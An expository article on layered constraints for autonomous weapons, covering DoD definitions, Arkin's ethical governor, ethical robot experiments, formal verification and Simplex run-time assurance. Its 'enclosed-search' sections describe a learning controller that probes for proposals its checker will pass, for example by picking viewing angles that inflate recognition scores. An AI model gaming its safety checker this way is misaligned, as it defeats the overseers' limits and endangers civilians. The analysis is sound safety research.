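# Ethical governors and run-time assurance as layered constraints on autonomous weapons

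## Delegated objectives, fixed rules and the idea of a separate checker

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Some proposals for keeping such weapons within the law split the control software into two parts. A flexible part, which may plan or learn, proposes actions, and a simpler part can block them before they reach the weapon. The ethical governor proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the run-time assurance systems that engineers build into aircraft, and the geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must stay inside or outside, all use this design. For all of them, it remains an open question whether the simpler part keeps a weapon with broad authority bound by rules or only sets outer limits on an open-ended search for military advantage.

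### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use these systems. Engaging a target roughly means attacking it. A weapon that can do this without further operator input counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. For example, a homing missile fired at one particular tank is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its seeker.

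Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, because the commander chose only the model and the weapon selects which tank to attack. This test classifies some very simple machines as autonomous, and it would include more if the department had not excluded mines from the directive.

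This wording binds nobody outside the United States, and many people would define the term differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the American categories depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. Arkin, in a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), borrowed a definition in which the machine pulls the trigger without a human starting or confirming the attack, and listed mines among the existing machines that come close to it. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the term to cover both drones and the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,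 also finds no agreement on what the words mean but, as the title indicates, favors a milder remedy. There are also no binding international rules, after what Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counts as 13 years of UN talks.

The American directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September with no widely reported replacement, so the 2023 wording is still the one to work from.

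### Two kinds of order

The American definition covers two very different kinds of order. The first is a fixed rule, such as "fire at radar emitters of type X in box Y until 14:00", which names the action, the trigger, the place and the time at which the authority expires. The machine has to recognise whether a signal is of type X and comes from inside the box. Before launch, an officer can work through almost everything the weapon might do. The weapon is still autonomous, because the order names a class of target and no person picks the individual emitter.

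"Keep this sector free of hostile drones" is a delegated objective because it specifies a result and leaves the means open. The system has to work out where to patrol, whether to intercept early or save its ammunition, whether to go after the drones or the crew launching them, and what counts as "hostile" in a given situation. Two systems could behave quite differently and both comply with the same objective.

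The best-documented attacks so far are closer to fixed rules than to delegated objectives. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. People chose the area, and software identified the targets inside it. The article also describes a Russian drone that flew in July 2026 with no link to an operator. Its operators had given it a narrow order, to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Narrowing the order therefore doesn't by itself prevent civilian deaths.

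For the other end of the scale, CSIS describes a system that receives a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. Bondar and Mande judge that nobody has fielded this from end to end, with Russia's V2U drone the closest. (A few pages later they credit Russia with fielding "fully autonomous systems", so a good deal depends on how much one asks of the word.)

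Lost communications and speed both give forces reason to delegate objectives. Most drones need a continuous connection to an operator, and electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it. A drone can still follow a fixed rule without the connection, but nobody can rewrite the rule after launch, and an enemy can defeat it by switching off the type X radars at noon. A system given an objective keeps choosing actions as the situation changes, which is close to what Arkin had in mind in 2017 when he wrote that robots would need to carry on as a human soldier would when communications fail. Arkin also expected relatively slow human decisions to hold these systems back more and more as they grew faster and more complex. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, the small kind that a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to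 six people. No army can staff thousands of drones at that ratio or write rules in advance for every turn of a fight that lasts seconds.

### Controller, checker, fallback

If an order leaves the means open, something has to stop the system from choosing forbidden ones. The common engineering solution has three parts. The primary controller is the flexible component that proposes actions, and it may be a planner, a machine-learned policy or a human pilot. The constraint layer, or checker, is a separate component that can block, alter or replace those actions. The fallback is what the layer imposes when it rejects a proposed action, such as holding fire, turning back or asking the operator.

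In each cycle, sensors collect data about the surroundings, and the controller compares possible actions and proposes one. The checker receives the proposal with some description of the situation and tests it against a list of encoded limits. The machine carries out the proposal if it passes and the fallback if it fails. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

Designers keep the checker separate so that it can be small. Nobody can list in advance everything a large learned controller might propose, but engineers can inspect a checker with a few dozen explicit tests line by line and sometimes prove it correct. The checker's refusals do not depend on how the controller arrived at a proposal. Simplex-type run-time assurance adds a verified backup controller and a calculation of whether the machine can still return to safety.

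Designs of this kind differ mostly in what happens when the checker refuses an action. Arkin's governor permits firing only if the attack breaks no prohibition and a human commander has created an obligation to carry it out. His chapter for UNODA surveys several related designs. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Brutzman and colleagues monitored an undersea vehicle's mission for violations before they occurred, and tested the idea on a search in which the vehicle had to avoid off-limits regions. Vanderelst and Winfield, in Bristol, added a separate layer to an ordinary robot controller. The layer predicts what a proposed behaviour would lead to and can suggest a better one. They tested it on two small humanoid robots. Dennis and colleagues gave unmanned civil aircraft a way to rank plans and select the most ethical one available, which matters when every option is bad, such as when fuel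 is low. Arkin called all of this very early basic research and estimated that battlefield use was a decade or two away.

The American directive expresses the same idea through a requirement on results. Systems must complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and a system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The directive does not specify whether a separate component ends the engagement.

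The limits come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how a force may fire on a given mission. Three legal principles are the most important. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Military necessity allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose, and never force that the law otherwise forbids.

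### A patrol drone on a convoy route

An invented case makes the parts easier to hold apart. An armed drone patrols a 40-kilometre supply road. Its order is a delegated objective: protect the route until the convoy has passed. The controller scores each possible action by the estimated probability that the convoy gets through unharmed. The checker enforces three limits:

- **Map boundary.** The drone, and anything it fires at, must be within 2 kilometres of the road.
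- **Protected sites.** No weapon may land within 300 metres of any place on a stored list, which includes a clinic, a school and a pumping station.
- **Minimum confidence.** The recognition software must assign a probability of at least 0.90 that the target is a hostile armed vehicle or drone.

The fallback is to hold fire, keep circling and send the picture to an operator if the link works.

Suppose a pickup truck stops at a bend 700 metres from the road. The recognition software assigns a probability of 0.93 that it is a hostile vehicle with a heavy gun. The controller estimates that striking the truck would raise the convoy's chance of getting through from 0.80 to 0.95, so it proposes the strike. The truck is inside the boundary and 0.93 clears the threshold, but the checker rejects the strike because the truck is too close to the clinic, at 250 metres. The drone keeps circling. If the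 truck then drives 100 metres further from the clinic, the checker allows the same strike.

The objective, the quantity the controller tries to maximize, is the probability that the convoy survives. The three limits are constraints, which rule out some actions but do not rank the rest. Let *U(a)* be the score of an action *a*, and let *C* be the set of actions that break no limit. A controller designed without regard to the checker proposes the action with the highest *U(a)* overall, and the drone uses the fallback whenever that action lies outside *C*. A controller that can try again after a refusal, or that has learned which proposals fail, moves toward the action with the highest *U(a)* inside *C*.

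A heavy penalty in the score does not do the same job as a constraint, because a large enough military gain can outweigh it. Suppose the designers drop the protected-site limit and instead subtract 0.10 from the score of any strike within 300 metres of the clinic. The strike on the truck gains 0.15, so it still comes out 0.05 ahead and the controller still proposes it. A penalty of 0.20 would stop this strike, but not one that gains 0.25. The constraint rules out the strike whatever the gain, even when the gun on the truck is about to destroy the whole convoy.

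Constraints alone give a machine no reason to act. A drone that never leaves its hangar satisfies all its constraints. The Department of Defense accounts for this in its glossary, which defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly says this does not mean never engaging targets. Any fielded system will therefore have both an objective and constraints, with some tension between them.

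### Rule-bound authority or an enclosed search

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about what the checker has achieved.

On the rule-bound view, broad authority and lawful conduct are compatible because the checker enforces the law separately from the mission. Arkin compares the machine to a soldier, who also receives a mission in general terms and chooses how to carry it out, but must stay within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A machine with those limits encoded is in the same position, perhaps a better one, since it has no need to protect itself by shooting when it is unsure and no fear or anger to cloud the decision. Designers can then give the controller as much freedom to plan as they like, because the checker rules out hitting the clinic however the controller arrived at the plan to strike the truck.

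On the enclosed-search view, the checker does not change the character of the system. The controller still ranks actions by military advantage, and the checker only removes some of them from the list. The remaining actions scored well and broke no written limit, but they may include some that nobody had in mind when writing the limits. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not discuss checkers but makes the underlying point that learning weapons in general can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. The patrol drone might, for instance, settle on a viewing angle from which the recognition software gives 0.91 for vehicles that would score 0.70 from any other angle. People may also seek looser limits. A commander who loses trucks to guns parked near clinics has a motive to ask for the protected radius to be cut to 200 metres.

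Both sides expect the checker to stop some bad strikes, but they disagree about what a pass shows. On the rule-bound view, a pass is good evidence that the law and the commander would allow the strike. On the enclosed-search view, it shows only that the strike met three numerical tests, which become less informative about the strike as the controller searches harder.

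## Arkin's ethical governor, step by step

According to Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first program that reasoned explicitly about the ethics of a machine's actions. Arkin built the prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The final report to that office, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists four mechanisms for keeping a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war. One builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, one uses a computer model of guilt to change behaviour after an unethical action, and one tells operators what they are taking responsibility for. The remaining mechanism, the governor, blocks forbidden attacks at the last moment.

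### Between the controller and the weapon

Arkin had in mind a robot whose primary controller combines a mission planner with faster routines that react to its immediate surroundings. The governor sits between this controller and the low-level software that moves the vehicle and releases weapons. It acts only on proposals to use lethal force and leaves ordinary behaviour, such as flying a search pattern, alone. Its designers thought of it as an add-on that provides a mandatory second check, and it could also be fitted to a robot with no planner.

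The name comes from the governor that James Watt put on the steam engine, in which weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Arkin's governor is supposed to keep the use of force within limits regardless of the reasoning behind the controller's proposal, much as Watt's keeps the engine's speed within limits regardless of what the engine is driving. The comparison is a little generous, because the weighted arms respond to the engine's actual speed, while the ethical governor depends on the output of the robot's recognition software.

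The controller produces a response, *ρ*. If *ρ* is lethal and breaks a constraint, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the weapon doesn't fire. The governor also reports the broken constraint to the operator and the planner. The planner can then look for another way to attack.

### Turning sensor data into evidence

The governor's first process, evidential reasoning, turns incoming data into statements that are true or false, because nobody can test a camera image directly against a legal rule.

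The perception software gives each object it detects a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty *λ*. Each class has a threshold *τ*, which people set before the mission. If *λ* meets the threshold, the governor records that the target is "discriminated", meaning identified well enough to attack. It also records statements about the surroundings, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or close to a medical facility. It keeps all these statements on a shared list, the evidence blackboard, which it rebuilds every time the controller proposes an action.

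This step discards information. With a threshold of 0.90, a target at 0.91 and a target at 0.99 produce the same statement, so later steps cannot distinguish them. For a target below the threshold, the design allows the robot to manoeuvre for a better look. It also allows for outside intelligence from the military's planned information network, although the designers had not yet decided how to combine it with the robot's own data.

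### What a constraint looks like

Each rule is a short record. This is the prototype's rule on cultural property:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | Target is discriminated AND target is close to a cultural landmark |

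A further field, the classification, assigns the rule to a principle such as military necessity or proportionality, so that the governor can work through the rules in order. The origin and the descriptions don't affect the decision, but they let an operator find out why the robot held its fire. The governor bases its decision on the rule's logical form. It checks the activity field to determine whether to consider the rule, so a prohibition that someone has switched off has no effect on the mission.

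Each rule is either a prohibition, which describes a situation in which the robot must not fire, or an obligation, which describes one in which it must. The governor keeps the rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which apply on every mission. Changing them requires "two-key" permission, meaning separate authorisation from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can be prohibitions or obligations.

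No part of this learns from data the way a neural network does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan exclude that kind of learning from the ethical components in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion paper on who is responsible for the robot's actions. They do so partly in reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that operators can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine they can't predict. The only adaptive component is the one based on guilt. It may change the explicit list of constraints only between missions, and the operator has to see the changes.

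### The decision to fire

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then goes through four tests:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds fire.
2. Is every active prohibition false? A single true one blocks the attack. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. In other cases the robot reports the refusal and replans.
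3. Is at least one active obligation true? If none is, the robot leaves the target alone and continues its mission.
4. Can the governor find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected damage acceptable? If not, it blocks the attack.

Let *D* be the identification test, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ the prohibitions, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations and *P* the proportionality test. The robot may fire only if

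*D* and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ) and *P*.

The default is therefore not to fire. Most safety systems allow any action that breaks no rule, but this one also requires a reason to fire that a person wrote down beforehand. Arkin and colleagues argue that a lethal action must be obligatory, because permissibility alone is inadequate, and that spelling out the obligations makes it clearer what the operator has accepted responsibility for.

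The patrol drone in the convoy example has a checker with three limits and no obligations, so the strike goes ahead once the pickup truck has moved far enough from the clinic. Under Arkin's governor, the strike would also need a rule such as "engage armed vehicles within 2 kilometres of the road". However broad its objective, the controller could fire only where someone had written a fairly narrow rule requiring it to. For the rule-bound view, this is the best feature of the design, because it turns a delegated objective back into a list of fixed rules at the moment of firing. But it also means the robot can't shoot at a threat that nobody foresaw. Commanders who dislike that restriction can write very broad obligations, and then the third test stops very little.

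The default also protects only against missing obligations, because the robot holds its fire unless an obligation requires it to shoot. If someone forgets to write a prohibition, or the evidence generator never records that a mosque is nearby, the prohibition can't come out true and the attack moves on to the next test. With no prohibitions at all, the robot would shoot at anything its orders mention, subject only to identification and the estimate of damage.

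### The optimizer inside the governor

The first three tests give yes-or-no answers. The fourth is a search, and it runs inside the governor itself.

The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers the release positions from which that weapon would succeed and discards any that would break a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates the "carnage", which is damage to structures plus casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces, and keeps the position with the least. If even that position does too much damage for the importance of the target, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the search repeats these steps with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the governor blocks the attack.

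The designers made up the weapon data for the demonstration. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of success | Combatant damage radius | Noncombatant damage radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

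A second invented table sets how much collateral damage the governor accepts. Military necessity here is a priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high) that comes with the target:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

"High" is the top of the scale, so at level 5 only the prohibitions still restrain the attack.

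The procedure tries the most effective weapon first, even when it is also the most destructive, and returns the first weapon that keeps civilian harm under the limit. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use the GBU-12, which may not be the least harmful way to attack the convoy. If some release position for the bomb is acceptable, the procedure never considers a Hellfire strike, even one that would hurt nobody other than the target. It puts effectiveness first and reduces civilian harm afterwards, within a limit that depends on how much the military wants the target destroyed.

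People who take the enclosed-search view worry about a controller that searches for ways past the checker. In this design, part of the checker also searches for a way to make the attack possible. It doesn't propose attacks itself, and it re-tests the prohibitions at every release position, which is a real safeguard. But the governor can still turn a proposal that would fail in its original form into an approved attack with a different weapon from a different position.

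### A funeral and a convoy

The designers tested the prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's mission simulator, with an unmanned aircraft on a hunter-killer mission. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The area had two kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. Since there were no known high-priority targets nearby, the military necessity value was 2.

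In the first scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in the cemetery. The scenario is based on a real case, reported by the Associated Press in 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. After the simulated controller proposes an attack, the blackboard records that the target is discriminated, is a muster of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark. The last of these triggers the cultural-property prohibition. The governor suppresses the attack without evaluating obligations or weapons and sends the planner the reason, and the aircraft flies on.

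In the second scenario, a convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The governor then searches for a position from which to release a GBU-12. One position would result in damage to the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Damage to the apartment building would be excessive for a target of this importance. The governor eventually finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

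The table classifies a possible death in the taxi as low collateral damage, which level 2 allows. If the target's priority, which came with the mission, had been 1, the governor would have refused the same bomb from the same position.

The governor also did not have to consider the Hellfires, because of the order of its search. One missile has a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, and all four would have about a 59% chance if their results were independent. Their noncombatant radius is 20 feet, compared with 2,000 for the bomb, so they might well have left the taxi unharmed. A human officer might still have preferred the bomb, but would have had to compare it with the missiles first.

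The wording of the rules also explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. The cultural-property rule forbids attacking a target that is *close to* a landmark, so the first attack was forbidden whatever the weapon. The hospital rule forbids only attacking or damaging the hospital itself, so the search could still consider aim points that avoided it. If the programmer had written the hospital rule in the same form as the cultural-property rule, it would have forbidden the attack on the convoy too.

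The two simulated scenarios show that the logic runs and gives the results its designers intended on cases they chose. That was a reasonable aim for a first prototype, and Arkin and colleagues describe their work as proof of concept only, with constraints that may not capture what a battlefield requires. Two runs can't establish an error rate. The designers also assumed that accurate target discrimination was possible, which they called a major assumption. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the relevant information up front. The obvious objections are that sensors might not be able to supply it in a war, and that a table might not be able to stand in for a legal judgment about proportionality.

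A less obvious gap is that the demonstrations tested the governor only with a simple controller, which in both runs proposed an attack on any enemy it identified. It didn't learn which proposals fail, and it couldn't choose approaches that would make the evidence look better. A controller that searched for proposals the governor would approve would be a harder test.

### Who may overrule it

The governor's answer ends up in a variable called permission-to-fire. A human can reverse it in either direction, and Arkin and colleagues set out the four cases:

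| Governor | Operator override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon can't fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Weapon can't fire |

A single operator can override the system to stop an attack at once, without giving a reason, as with an emergency stop. Firing against the governor's advice requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must also read and tick off an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate. The system is then designed to report the override to higher authority, military lawyers and international authorities. The paper argues that a robot overridden in this way is no longer autonomous and has become an extension of the people who gave the order.

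The table is an exclusive-or, so an override flips whatever the governor has decided. If software implemented this literally and an operator hit the stop just as the governor changed from "may fire" to "do not fire", the override would release the weapon. The two-key requirement prevents this only if the software checks the direction of each override separately, so a real implementation would do better with separate commands for allowing and stopping fire.

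Arkin and colleagues include a firing override in their published design, but they are uneasy about it. They allow for it because the philosopher Michael Walzer held that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of imminent catastrophe, and they insist that only humans should make that decision. They don't generally recommend using the override, and add that it may be wise to leave it out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

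The operator also takes on responsibility before launch. The advisory software shows every obligation in the mission's rules, one at a time, and the operator has to accept each and then type a name. In the test of this software, an experimenter played a naive user. This showed that the screens appear in the right order, but not whether real operators read them. Operators may accept the obligations without reading them, as people often do with software licences.

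### Machines that choose instead of veto

The fallback in Arkin's governor is to do nothing, which suits a weapon because not firing is usually the cautious choice. Inaction suits other robots less well, since a robot that stands still may let someone come to harm. The Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues Blum and Liu therefore built a consequence engine, which compares actions by their predicted results. Their paper *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) describes a small wheeled robot that shares an arena with a hole in the ground and a second robot standing in for a human.

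Every half second the engine simulates about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead, and scores the danger to the robot and the human. In the illustrative scoring, 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Standing still might score 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, while driving into the human's path scores 4 for both, so the robot picks the collision.

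With one "human" to save, the robot succeeded every time. The team then added a second. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title, gives the results of 33 runs: the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times, even though there was time to save one. It would start towards one, detect the other and change course until it was too late to save either. Each half-second decision was sensible by itself, but nothing in the engine committed the robot to finishing a rescue. The experiment also made perception easy, because the hole was virtual and a tracking system gave the robot the position of everything. The simulations ran on a laptop. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) later applied the idea to humanoid robots in four experiments, with one robot again playing the human.

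Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues asked whether one could prove that such a machine chooses correctly. In their paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a program called Ethan steers an unmanned civil aircraft. When the aircraft's normal plans run out, a planner supplies new ones, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. Ethan ranks the plans by their most serious violation and picks the least bad. If the brakes fail on the runway, for example, Ethan turns left and risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, because turning right risks hitting a worker and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft.

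The proof used model checking, in which software tests whether a property holds in every state a program can reach. In the scenario, an intruder aircraft on a collision course could appear or disappear at any moment. The property was that whenever Ethan chooses a plan that violates some concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each check took under half a minute.

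The proof guarantees only the choice among plans and takes their labels as given. The labels in the study were correct because the researchers hard-coded the planners for each scenario. If a planner failed to notice the worker beside the runway, Ethan would steer towards the worker and the proof would still hold. The later journal version, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), includes this qualification in its claim that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

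The guarantee also has an exception. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises the earlier result as showing that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. Some such exception is unavoidable for an aircraft without brakes, because it has to go somewhere. In a weapon the same rule would be alarming, because it could let the weapon choose the least unlawful of several unlawful strikes. Arkin's governor avoids this by always having "don't fire" available.

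The 2015 paper also applied model checking to Winfield's consequence engine, after rewriting it for a simulated five-by-five grid. The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human. They did prove the weaker claim that a human in danger does not fall if the robot can reach them safely. On this grid the first human never fell, and the second fell about 72% of the time. The paper also lists a limit that matters for any checker, which is that the engine evaluates one action at a time and so can't detect when a harmless-looking move leads to a position where every remaining option is bad.

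Proofs like these require someone to specify what the machine should guarantee, which is still unsettled. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what properties a machine ethics system should have, and doubt that collecting values from the people affected is enough to ensure the system behaves correctly.

### Civilian governors in 2026, and weapons

Recent systems based on the governor are mostly for civilian robots. Arkin helped rebuild it for health care, where it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers and steps in when, for example, someone raises their voice. In 2026, two more designs took the idea in opposite directions.

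*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) stays close to Arkin's use of explicit rules. Its enforcer supervises a care robot for patients with diabetes, using nine rules with ranked exceptions. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot refuses and explains why, but if the patient's glucose is low, it brings an approved snack and tells a nurse. The enforcer gave the expected answer in all 750 test cases and added 76 milliseconds on average. As in Arkin's scenarios, the researchers supplied the robot's perceptions, so the tests show only that the software follows its rules when its information is correct.

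The default, however, is the reverse of Arkin's. If no rule applies, the enforcer assumes the rules are complete, treats the robot's behaviour as ethical and lets it continue. The researchers list incomplete rules among the threats to their results. For a care robot this default is probably the only practical one, since it can't wait for an obligation before every movement. A weapon with this default would fire whenever no rule covered the case.

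Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, put a learned language model where Arkin had logical rules. It reads a written description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score,

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*,

where *U* is one minus the model's highest class probability and *V* is the variance of the probabilities. If *R* reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. On validation examples the model was right about 73% of the time. It correctly flagged 866 unacceptable actions and missed 419, so about a third of them got through. Its error on new examples also grew during training, a sign that it was memorising the old ones. The figures come from text classification, and the robot arm existed only in simulation.

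A miss rate of a third would rule this out for weapons. Even with a better model, engineers couldn't read a learned checker line by line, which was the reason for having a separate checker, and its errors can be as hard to predict as those of the controller it supervises.

None of this work reports an ethical governor on a fielded weapon. Arkin's final report to the Army describes simulated test scenarios, and eight years later Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) still classed that line of research as simulation based. They knew of only two efforts, one by their own group, that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. Armies seldom publish their weapons' control software, so a fielded governor could exist without any public record, but there is no known case.

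## Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Ethical governors have mostly stayed in simulators and laboratories, but a simpler kind of constraint layer, run-time assurance (RTA), has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. RTA monitors a system in operation and overrides the primary controller when the system is about to break a safety limit. Engineers have reinvented the idea many times, for cars, spacecraft, robot arms and engines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists its names in a separate note, including "emergency braking" and "sandboxing".

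The mathematical theory behind RTA provides guarantees about physical limits such as height, speed and distance, so whether they also apply to a decision to fire depends on what the proofs assume.

### From requested action to actual action

An RTA mechanism is a function. Its inputs are the state of the system, *x* (position, speed and whatever else determines how the machine will move), and the action *u* that the primary controller requests. Its output is the action *u′* that the machine carries out:

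*u′* = *R*(*x*, *u*).

The output must keep the system within its limits. Among the actions that do so, it should be the one closest to the request. Most of the time, the output and the request are identical.

A proof about *R* therefore holds for any primary controller, even one full of bugs. Engineers can replace the primary controller without reverifying the layer, and a more complicated controller doesn't make the proof harder. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against RTA where a simple, well-tested controller would do, because the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for hackers.

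### The parts of Simplex

The best-known form of RTA is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described in the mid-1990s. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its original purpose as upgrading control software safely while the system kept running. Operators could try out a new controller because a trusted one was ready to take over. The title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarizes the idea.

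Simplex adds three parts to the primary controller. The backup controller is simple and may do nothing except bring the system to safety. A monitor calculates whether the system is about to leave the region from which the backup can still recover. The decision logic uses that result to choose which controller's commands reach the machine. In a self-driving car, the primary controller might be a learned driving policy and the backup might be full braking in a straight line.

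The backup, the monitor and the decision logic are the parts that must be proven correct. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers, including the original ones, assume a verified backup and a correct switch. They write that all the safety guarantees are lost without that verification.

### Why obeying the limit now is not enough

The constraint set contains all states that break no limit at this moment, while the safe set contains only the states from which the system can still avoid breaking a limit later. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

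The mathematical property that makes a safe set safe is forward invariance: a system that starts in the set never leaves it. In symbols, for a safe set *S*,

if *x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S*, then *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

Since *S* lies inside the constraint set, a system that stays in *S* never violates a constraint. The size of *S* depends on what the controller can do; better brakes, for example, make it larger.

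Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that approaches a wall and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/2 metres, so at distance *d* the vehicle is safe if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. With the wall 50 metres away, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 50) = 10 m/s, and full braking from that speed stops the vehicle at the wall after ten seconds. At 12 m/s it needs 72 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. It remains in the constraint set for more than five seconds before the impact, although the collision is already inevitable.

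A monitor therefore has to test both the present state and the state a request would lead to. Suppose it runs every tenth of a second. The vehicle is 50 metres from the wall at 9.95 m/s, and the primary controller requests full acceleration, also 1 m/s². The present state is safe, because 9.95² is about 99 and the limit is 100. But if the layer allowed the request, a tenth of a second later the vehicle would be 49 metres away and travelling at 10.05 m/s, where the highest safe speed is about 9.9. The layer has to reject the request and brake now. Winfield's consequence engine, which had no safe set, could miss dangers of this kind.

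### Switching and trimming

Simplex replaces the whole request at once, which passengers may find unpleasant. If the system stays at the edge of the safe set, the commands can switch back and forth quickly enough to wear out the machinery, a problem engineers call chatter.

The alternative is a least-change filter, which looks for the safe action closest to the requested one. Most filters of this type use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter solves a small optimization problem at every step:

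choose *u′* to minimize ‖*u′* − *u*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. This limit is very loose far from the edge of the safe set and tightens to zero at the edge. A barrier function is valid only if, at every point in the safe set, the machine can take some action that satisfies the condition. Finding such a function is usually the hardest part of applying the method.

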